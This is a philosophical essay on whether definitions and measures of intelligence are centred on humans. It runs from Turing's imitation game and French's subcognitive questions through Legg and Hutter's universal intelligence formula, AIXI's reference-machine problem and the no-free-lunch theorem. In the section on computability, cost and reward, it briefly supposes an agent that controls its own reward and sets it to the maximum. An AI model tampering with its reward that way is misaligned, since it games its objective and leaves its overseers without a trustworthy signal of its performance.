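# Intelligence Beyond the Human Case: Definitions, Possible Minds and the Independence of Goals

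## What it means for a conception of intelligence to be centred on humans

People use the word "intelligence" for a range of loosely related abilities, such as learning from experience, reasoning, solving problems and coping with unfamiliar situations. Psychologists measure it in people with standard tests, biologists look for it in crows and chimpanzees, and computer scientists have tried since the 1950s to build it into machines. Researchers in these fields have never agreed on one definition. A *conception of intelligence* is an account of what intelligence consists in, which can serve as the basis for a definition or a measure. A conception is *anthropocentric* when it centres on humans in some way, and it is not obvious that any conception can avoid this.

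Children first hear adults call classmates, doctors and chess players intelligent, and only later extend the word to dogs, octopuses and software. A philosopher who then writes a definition that doesn't mention humans still has to check it against a sense of the word formed by human cases. If the definition implies that a beehive is more intelligent than its beekeeper, either the definition is wrong or the philosopher's sense of the word is too narrow, and there is no one who learned the word differently to decide which.

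### Origin, examples, yardstick, requirement

A conception of intelligence can involve humans in four ways, which are easy to confuse. First, humans are the *origin* of the concept, since people formed it in dealing with other people. Second, they supply its *standard examples*, the cases that come to mind first. Proudfoot (2022) points out in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that people in the 1940s regarded chess as a paradigm of intellectual activity, and so an early test of machine intelligence was a game of chess.

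A *human yardstick* goes further by using human tasks or human scores as the unit of measurement. Elaine Rich, for example, defines artificial intelligence as the field of getting computers to do whatever people do better "at the moment". Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that this definition is anthropocentric and dependent on the date. A program would no longer belong to the field once it outperformed people, even though the program itself had not changed.

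Last, a definition may include a *human requirement*, a condition that only something sufficiently like a human could meet. For example, someone might define a mental ability partly by the nerve tissue that carries it out. It would then be logically impossible for a silicon computer to have the ability, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, so no experiment could show that one did.

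Only the human requirement excludes non-human minds by definition, and none of the other three entails it. Similarly, engineers rate engines in horsepower without concluding that an engine must resemble a horse.

### Heat and "tasty"

The concept of heat began with human sensation, but its modern definition makes no reference to humans. People first knew heat by touch, which can mislead. A metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, even after a night in which both have reached the same temperature. Thermometers gave readings that did not depend on touch. Physicists eventually explained what those readings measured, and they now define heat as energy that passes from a hotter body to a colder one because of the difference in temperature. This definition also revised the earlier concept, because people relying on touch had not distinguished temperature, heat and the speed at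 which a material conducts heat.

The concept "tasty" has remained tied to how eaters respond to food. A chemist can list every compound in a stew, but the stew is tasty because eaters enjoy it, and no instrument could show that they were all mistaken. Philosophers call such a concept *response-dependent*, meaning that whether it applies to a thing depends on how suitable observers respond to that thing in suitable conditions.

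In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of answers for lay readers, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asks whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to human intelligence. He answers "Not yet", because researchers cannot yet characterise in general which computational procedures they want to call intelligent. Someone might have given a similar answer about heat before there was a theory of it.

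The mathematician Alan Turing titled the last section of a 1948 report "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote there that the extent to which we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on its properties. He added that if we can explain and predict its behaviour, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in it. Proudfoot takes this literally and reads Turing as holding that intelligence is response-dependent, as colour and beauty are on some accounts.

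Intelligence may not be *simply* like "tasty", because judgements of intelligence depend on how a performance came about, including facts that the people judging did not know. Suppose a student cheats in an examination, an example that Millière and Rathkopf use for another purpose. Teachers who admired the marks withdraw their judgement when they learn how the student got them, whereas diners who learn that a stew came out of a tin do not conclude that it was never tasty. A defender of response-dependence can say that the suitable observers are the well-informed ones, but the more information those observers need, the more the facts, rather than the observers' responses, determine what counts as intelligent.

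Klotz (2026) takes a mixed view in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, treating intelligence as a "thick evaluation", a judgement that both describes and appraises behaviour in a situation, as "brave" does. On this view, the conception is centred on humans because we set the standards of appraisal. We choose technology and culture as the marks of a successful species, and then find that the trait which produces them is the key to success. Klotz proposes persistence as a more neutral mark. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. The comparison is a fair reason to be cautious about the *value* of intelligence. It gives much weaker support to the claim that intelligence itself depends on the appraiser's standards, since we don't consider horseshoe crabs intelligent for having lasted so long.

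Those who want a definition of intelligence like that of heat have often tried to base it on the pursuit of goals. McCarthy himself defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In this approach, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever returns observations and rewards to it. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent. A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. *Instrumental rationality* is skill at choosing means to any given end, so a burglar and a locksmith may be equally skilled. None of these definitions refers to humans, which is why Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter could use these terms to define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

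Ng doubts that the vocabulary of environments and rewards covers enough, since a program that generates pictures has no clear version of either. He instead defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more that a chosen set of judges cannot tell from the originals, within some tolerance. This definition does not mention humans, but Ng accepts that it makes a species producing offspring generation after generation an expression of intelligence. Most readers will feel that something has gone wrong there, judging by a sense of intelligence they learned from human cases.

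### The imitation game and the seagull

The most famous proposal for testing machines uses humans as both the judge and the standard of comparison. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the opening version, an interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to work out from their typewritten answers which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He later restated the game with a machine against a man, and predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

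The typewriter and the closed door keep looks and voice out of the contest, but not other human traits. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the reply is 105621, which is a hundred short. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says that these same faults, slowness and bad arithmetic, would give away a man who tried to pass for a machine.

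Turing himself saw the objection that machines might do something that deserves the name of thinking and yet is "very different from what a man does". He called it very strong, but answered that if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection". The answer holds for machines that succeed. It makes success sufficient for thinking but implies nothing about machines that fail, so the game, as Turing used it, does not make resemblance to humans a requirement for thinking. It imposes that requirement when people treat failure as evidence that a machine does not think.

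French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but argues that it is useless as a test. He asks the reader to imagine a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds all fail, because the test is for flight as practised by a Nordic seagull.

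The parable works only if conversation is equally revealing, and French argues that it is. He calls a question *subcognitive* if the answer reveals unconscious mental structure, above all the web of associations that a person builds up over a lifetime. The interrogator polls a group of people the day before the game, asks both players the same questions, and picks as human the player whose answers are closer to the average. The questions might ask the players to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. English speakers find the cereal name dreadful because it echoes "ugly" and "blob", but they find the bear's name rather sweet because "snugly" and "cuddly" outweigh "ugly". The interrogator might also ask the players to rate dry leaves as hiding places. No dictionary links the two, but anyone who has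 played in a heap of autumn leaves will give them a few points.

French argues that banning such questions would not help, because ordinary questions about categories and analogies draw on the same web. Bodily differences would also show in the answers. A being exactly like us except for eyes on its knees would experience crawling, cycling and long trousers differently, and enough questions would expose it, though nobody thinks the position of the eyes has anything to do with intelligence. French believes that any intelligence needs *some* web of this kind beneath its conscious thought, but he denies that it has to be ours. Ten years later, in *Peeking behind the screen*, he called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" for general machine intelligence.

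French's premise that a machine could acquire human associations only by living as humans do is open to attack. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, argued that a disembodied computer could answer such questions from the statistics of a large body of text. His program searched some 350 million web pages for words that occur together. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple cases because it could not take account of context and the relations between words. But that finding concerned one crude program. Present language models, which are trained on large amounts of human writing to predict and produce text, use Turney's approach with far better means, and French's prediction that no machine without a human life could pass now looks much less safe. His point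 about what the game measures does not depend on that prediction, because a machine that rated "Flugly" as people do would have shown a command of human associations, wherever it got them.

Proudfoot's reading of Turing offers another way out. On that reading, the game sets the conditions under which an observer's response counts, rather than measuring the machine's behaviour: a computer thinks if, in the actual world and in an unrestricted game, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator. (The words "in the actual world" exclude imaginary machines that answer from a huge look-up table.) But the interrogator's task is to say which player is *human*, and a machine can appear intelligent without appearing human. A machine that answered every sum instantly and correctly might well strike the interrogator as intelligent but would still lose the game.

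### Errors in judging other minds

People who compare humans with animals or machines can make two different mistakes. One is *anthropomorphism*, which is attributing human traits to something that may lack them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe it as automatic and unconscious even in experts. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were widespread and increasingly common in work on language models. The other mistake is *anthropocentrism*, which may lead someone to overlook a mind because it is not human.

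Comparative psychologists have long guarded against anthropomorphism with Morgan's Canon, a rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes where lower ones will do. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the Canon gives no protection against the opposite bias, anthropocentrism, which he divides into three kinds. Methodological anthropocentrism is the habit of testing animals on tasks at which humans excel. Evaluative anthropocentrism is the view that animals are interesting or intelligent only if they behave like us. Semantic anthropocentrism sets the meaning of a vague psychological term at the human level of ability, so that the term applies only to beings that reach that level.

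Buckner's main target is what he calls *anthropofabulation*, which combines the semantic error with an exaggeration by judging others against an inflated picture of what humans do. His example is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees respond appropriately to what a rival can see when they compete for something, but largely fail in cooperative tasks. Sceptics say that this is not genuine theory of mind, which they reserve for an abstract ability that works in every kind of situation. Yet Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic, has conceded that people do not rely on that ability in most everyday dealings, so chimpanzees are being held to a standard that people rarely meet.

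As a remedy, Buckner proposes David Hume's rule of applying the same hypothesis, and the same scepticism, to humans and animals. Experiments often break this rule, and a review that Buckner cites found that nearly every comparison of theory of mind was unequal in some way. Some studies, for instance, compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans, or tested children, but not apes, with a parent nearby. These flaws don't prove that chimpanzees have theory of mind, and Buckner grants that biased reasoning can reach the right answer.

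In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner extends the charge to comparisons between people and deep neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the possible example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a network before crediting it with human-like competence, while excusing human speakers' mistakes. One study found that people beat language models at deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

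Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two anthropocentric biases in the evaluation of language models. Both depend on the difference between *performance*, how well a system does on a task, and *competence*, what it could do under ideal conditions. *Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence, when something unrelated to competence may have caused it. For example, researchers can test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking directly which one it assigns the higher probability. Models often do better on the direct test. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand, and a model can be sensitive to grammar without meeting it.

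*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a machine which succeeds by a non-human method does not really have the ability. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that learns a general procedure for addition, different from the one people use. This model can add, unlike a system that has only memorised sums and would fail on new ones.

Auxiliary oversight is the more contestable charge, since an advocate can always find some extra demand to blame for a model's failure. When models that had done well on letter puzzles ("ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?") did worse with a scrambled alphabet, critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version required counting, which the models of the time were bad at. Millière and Rathkopf take this reply seriously, but they accept such an explanation only if the extra demand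 actually lowers performance and is independent of the ability in question. The most direct way to check is to examine the model's internal workings.

Millière and Rathkopf also answer the objection that models can only be measured against humans, since humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. They agree that inquiry must presumably begin with human abilities, but they want those abilities to serve as a template for the search, which researchers may revise in light of later findings, and not as conditions that any mind must satisfy. Research might then end with categories made for machines that are very different from the ones it began with. Generality keeps the search on its subject, because a method that carries over to new cases counts as competence, whoever or whatever uses it. That criterion doesn't refer to humans, though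 someone still has to choose the new cases.

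## Intelligence defined as success across all environments

The best-known definition of intelligence that does not refer to humans is based on definitions of human intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected ten of these, mostly by psychologists, and looked for common features. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and W. V. Bingham as the ability to solve new problems. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, included the ability to adapt oneself to circumstances. Nearly all the definitions describe an individual dealing with its surroundings. Words like "profit" and "success" imply a goal, though the psychologists don't specify which one, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual does not know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features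 in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the *effect* of whatever abilities a system has, including any that humans lack. Their definition names no specific mental abilities, while others list reasoning, planning or abstract thought. They also wanted an absolute score. An IQ measures a person relative to other people, and a relative score would be of little use for machines that may differ from one another by orders of magnitude.

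### The formula, term by term

To make their definition precise, Legg and Hutter have the agent and its environment take turns. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, but a better agent would keep count in case they are biased. The agent learns the goal from the reward, without language, much as a dog learns a trick from a trainer's treats.

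The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. They also admit only *computable* environments, those whose behaviour (including the probabilities of any chance events) a computer program could work out. That still leaves infinitely many, among them chess, coin-tossing and, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe.

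Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all count equally, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The rule 2k continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, yet examiners mark 10 as correct. An agent that prefers simple rules should therefore do well on average, and giving simple environments more weight makes this happen.

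K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen *reference machine* (an idealised computer that can run any program). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, whereas an irregular string of the same length generally has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an agent's score in a 10-bit environment is multiplied by 1/1,024.

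The definition ranks simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it excels in a single, fairly complex environment and fails everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. Agents that remember more or plan further ahead do better still. For instance, an agent at the foot of a playground slide may get a small reward for resting, nothing for climbing and a large reward for sliding down. If it considers only the next reward, it will mostly stay at the bottom.

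AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible Υ by construction. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis with an initial probability of 2^(−K), and revises these probabilities after each observation. It then takes the action with the highest future reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. No one can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general.

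Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank on their measure. Much of the human brain serves the human senses, so they thought some learning algorithms might not rank far below humans.

### How a change of reference machine reverses a ranking

K depends on the reference machine, and this is the measure's most serious problem. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

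| Environment | A's score | B's score | Complexity on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Market | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 bits | 2 bits |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A's total is 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003, or about 0.253, and B's is 0.075 + 0.1 + 0.028, or about 0.203. On machine 2 the maze and the market swap weights, and the totals become about 0.078 for A and 0.334 for B. Changing the machine therefore makes B the more intelligent agent by a wide margin, although neither agent behaves differently.

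The *invariance theorem* seems to rule this out. Under this theorem, changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because any universal machine can imitate any other if it is first given a translator program. If the translator is c bits long, an object's shortest program on the new machine is at most c bits longer than on the old one. The constant is the same for every object, so it hardly matters for an object whose complexity runs to millions of bits.

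But Υ gives most of its weight to the simplest environments, where a few bits are a large part of the total complexity. A difference of c bits in complexity can change a weight by a factor of 2^c. In the example, c is 3, which the theorem permits, and the weights of the maze and the market change eightfold in opposite directions. A's lead would be sure to survive only if its score were more than 8 × 8 = 64 times B's, but it was about 1.25 times B's. With a 20-bit translator, A's score would have to be about a trillion times B's.

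Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the effect can be on other machines. They take any *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that a program could carry out, such as doing nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but after the first departure the reward is zero for ever.

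An AIXI that uses this machine will obey. While it follows the policy, it sees what it would see in an ordinary world, so it never gets evidence against the threat. With the threshold set at 0.01, AIXI gives the threat a probability of about 99 per cent and expects less than 0.01 from any departure, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Leike and Hutter call the probabilities this agent starts with a *dogmatic prior*. If the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same and perform worse than random guessing.

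An AIXI built on one machine can have a Υ score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible when measured on another. Conversely, every computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some machine. For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which actions don't affect rewards during that lifetime, so every policy is equally good. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

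Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose one, but it is hard to turn that objection into a rule. One could require that the reference machine and some standard machine each be able to imitate the other using a short program. But with the threshold at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. (The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends on the policy, and "do nothing" is a short policy.) Someone would also have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by asking how likely random programs are to make one universal machine simulate another. He hoped the probabilities would settle on the natural machines, but no stable distribution exists.

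Later work describes more bad priors and a partial remedy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a "Gödel prior" that keeps a computable variant of AIXI from taking any action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, but notes that extra exploration alleviates the problem. One way to explore more is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An exploring agent can find out that a threat is empty. Exploration improves the agent, but the weights in Υ, and therefore the ranking, still depend on the reference machine.

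### Computability, cost and reward

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) counts this among the measure's major limitations. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, and no finite set of checks can establish that. But if we defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them. I think this comparison defends the definition, but it does not help the tester much, who must make a further choice about which computable measure to use in place of K, such as a measure of complexity that includes running time.

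The measure also takes no account of time or energy. Several writers have made efficiency part of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, for one, defines it as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter ask us to imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human does. We would not consider it *more* intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. The example is a good one, but it shows only that efficiency does not raise the degree of intelligence. It does not show that method is irrelevant. A table of ready-made answers, too large for any real machine, could earn as high a score as an ingenious program, and the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they simply do not care how the agent works if it performs well. Anyone who withdraws credit from a student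 on learning that she cheated will care. (Υ does register one kind of economy, since an agent that learns from fewer observations collects more reward.)

Another problem is that ordinary environments do not supply a reward signal. Ng's complaint about programs that generate pictures was an example of this. Legg and Hutter concede that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that humans make this interpretation internally, as when a hot stove causes pain. They could not give the agent control of its own reward, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they made it part of the environment for convenience.

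A harder problem remains even in the three-part model. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that works out the consequences of its actions just as AIXI does but chooses those that *minimise* reward. It gets the lowest score possible, and they remark that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. So the bottom of the scale takes as much skill at choosing means as the top. Υ measures instrumental rationality only in agents that already have reward as their final goal. (Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, cite AIXI for their own purposes.)

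*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in decision-making, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simple environments more weight. The weights then need some other justification. Weighting all environments equally would not solve the problem, because under the no-free-lunch theorem all agents would then do equally well on average.

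### Two attempts at a test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a working test. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. They generated programs at random and treated each as an environment. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a program, so simple environments turn up more often without anyone having to compute K. The reward in each cycle lay between −100 and +100. They also ran a second version of every program with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They discarded programs that ran for too long.

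Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the random agent came last, as intended. An agent that only tracked the average reward of each action did better, followed by several learning algorithms of increasing sophistication. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. In shorter trials it lost its advantage, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape and reversed the order of observation and reward.

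This is encouraging, but those were small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have "only provided one data point". They also explain that a different machine would shift the test's emphasis. A machine like Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists. A very simple machine would favour small abstract puzzles, like those in some IQ tests. They judged the test a success because the agents came out in the order they already expected.

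*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports a related test that compared 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Each participant went through seven environments of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in repeating patterns, with Good leaving positive rewards and Evil leaving negative ones. Participants had to work out which was which. The screen showed neutral symbols, with no skull and crossbones for Evil, so that people could not use what they already knew. The full test took 350 moves.

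On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, Q-learning scored 0.259 and the humans 0.237, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.506). Scores fell as the patterns became more complex (correlation −0.257 for humans and −0.444 for Q-learning), so they at least partly reflected difficulty.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The experimenters had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of the same general kind. They had also greatly simplified the environments and did not draw them from a universal machine. Legg and Veness thought the test was therefore far from Υ, and suspected that its simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

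I share that conclusion, but the scores alone do not support it. They fit equally well with the possibility, which Legg and Hutter had left open, that people are specialists who do no better than a modest algorithm when they cannot use their senses and knowledge. The conclusion depends on a prior conviction about how humans and Q-learning compare.

### Adaptation, prediction and dissipated work

Several of the psychologists' definitions are based on adaptation, whereas Legg and Hutter's is based on goals, and Robert Sternberg still regards intelligence as successful adaptation. This approach is attractive because living things succeed or fail by themselves, so no experimenter has to supply a reward. But it is hard to choose the measure of success. Legg and Hutter point out that if it were survival or the number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. The same difficulty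 arose with Klotz's horseshoe crabs. One can count only adaptation *by learning*, or only adaptation to new surroundings, but each restriction brings the definition closer to the one Legg and Hutter had already distilled.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six rival accounts: performance on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward optimisation, adaptation to an environment, efficiency of learning, and the ability to predict. Chen judges them by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one could be more or less satisfactory but not true or false. The new concept should be similar enough to the old concept, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. Zoologists made such a replacement when they stopped applying the word "fish" to whales, giving up some of the old usage for a concept they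 could discover more about.

Chen finds prediction the most promising of the six, but objects that it doesn't explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefit. Chen's *Extended Predictive Hypothesis* therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This would exclude a system that forecasts perfectly but never acts on its forecasts. However, "benefit" needs a standard, just as "reward" and "adaptation" do. Carnap's similarity criterion also tests every candidate definition against a usage that people formed by talking about people. Chen accepts this, and wants "intelligent" to mean the same in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he".

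Physics might seem a better place to look for a standard that owes nothing to us. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, a proposal from October 2026, starts from the fact that crystals, flames and hurricanes all build or maintain order without being intelligent. What they lack, Djordjevic argues, is internal structure that is *useful*, in that it helps the system predict and control what matters to it. The proposal has three quantities:

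- *Useful structure* is the amount of information, in bits, that a system's internal state carries about the future features of the world that matter to its survival or goal, beyond what its raw history of observations already gives.
- *Adaptive reach* is the probability that the system succeeds, averaged over a chosen range of environments.
- *Acquisition efficiency* is the useful structure gained per unit of work that the system dissipates while learning.

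A toy example shows how they differ. In each of eight rounds, an agent sees two bits, one that determines the correct action and one that is irrelevant. The first agent stores only the relevant bit, the second memorises all four combinations, and the third stores only the irrelevant bit. Djordjevic measures the work in multiples of the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

| Agent | Useful structure | Work | Efficiency | Adaptive reach | Training accuracy |
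|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 bit | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memorises everything | 1 bit | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Stores the irrelevant bit | 0 bits | 16 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Training accuracy does not distinguish the rule-learner from the memoriser, but only the rule-learner continues to succeed in environments with more irrelevant bits. This comparison is more useful than a single behavioural score because it gives a reason for ranking a compact rule above a table of answers. The figures for work are less persuasive because they are based on an assumption of two erasures per round for the small memory and three for the large one, not on measurements of a device.

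Djordjevic also distinguishes efficiency from capability. A trained system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition efficiency but need not have zero intelligence, which fits Legg and Hutter's remark about the rat. A physicist can measure the energy a system uses, but thermodynamics does not determine what counts as success. Djordjevic acknowledges that this criterion is a parameter, "not something derived from physics alone", and the range of environments is another.

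### Does the choice of machine bring humans back in?

Legg and Hutter claimed that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric" and depends on no subjective criteria. Leike and Hutter's results refute the second claim, at least until someone finds a privileged reference machine, but they do not refute the first. The formula contains no human standard or requirement. A reference machine on which doing nothing earns a very high score is arbitrary, but it does not favour humans. Mathematicians on another planet would also have to choose a machine, and for all we know they would choose one as simple as BF.

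Human judgment still helps decide whether a machine was a good choice. Legg and Veness trusted theirs partly because it ranked familiar algorithms in the expected order, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues distrusted a test on which people only matched Q-learning. Both checked the measure against cases that people already felt sure of. Such cases have less influence than a yardstick would. We can use a few of them to reject absurd machines and still accept surprising results from the machines that remain, just as early thermometer makers relied on touch to know that boiling water was hotter than ice.

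Thermometers, however, came to agree with one another far beyond the cases their makers had started from, which was a reason to believe that they all measured the same thing. Nobody has yet shown similar agreement among reference machines. Legg and Veness suggest that a more elaborate machine could imitate the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in life. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would not be especially human. But an octopus and a stockbroker live in the same space under the same physics and meet very different challenges, so whoever sets the probabilities has to decide whose life the test should resemble.

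## Whether a measure of intelligence has to choose a human range of tasks

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a test should resemble human life, at least for now. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC tests, which AI companies now use to compare their models. The *scope* of a measure of intelligence is the range of tasks it covers, and the case for a human scope runs as follows:

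1. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner does better than any other.
2. A measure that ranks learners therefore needs a narrower scope.
3. The only scope that we can specify and test is the range of human tasks.
4. A usable measure of intelligence is therefore centred on humans.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The first premise is the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. A small example shows why it is true. Suppose you have tested four mushrooms from a wood, found them all edible, and must guess whether each of four more is edible. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets of answers, and we assume that all 16 count equally.

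An optimist who guesses "edible" every time gets four right in 1 of the 16 cases, three right in 4, two right in 6, one right in 4 and none right in 1. That is 32 right answers in total, or an average of two per case. A pessimist who guesses "poisonous" every time also averages two. So does everyone else, because any guess about a particular mushroom is right in 8 of the 16 cases, and there are four guesses. Finding out the answers along the way doesn't help, because whatever the first few mushrooms turn out to be, the next one is edible in half of the remaining cases and poisonous in the other half.

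The result depends on counting all 16 cases equally, which means assuming that the mushrooms already tested are no guide to the rest, and nobody believes that about a real wood. Suppose instead there is an even chance that all the mushrooms are edible, and that otherwise the 16 cases are equally likely. The optimist now averages ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 right answers, and the pessimist ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

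Chollet gives this reply himself. The theorem counts every possible problem equally, whereas our universe has particular laws of physics and so contains only some kinds of problem. The first premise is therefore true, but it shows only that a measure must give some problems more weight than others. Legg and Hutter had already done that by favouring simple environments, without mentioning humans.

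### The dispute over whether humans are general

A measure of intelligence limited to human tasks would miss nothing important if human abilities covered everything worth testing. In December 2025, the technology news site The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". He considers human intelligence highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the kind that Legg and Hutter defined. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains have this ability, as an idealised computer does, and are "extremely general".

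LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), where they deny that humans have either kind of intelligence. They argue that even if brains could compute anything in principle, a brain with finite memory, time and attention can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. In their view, we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

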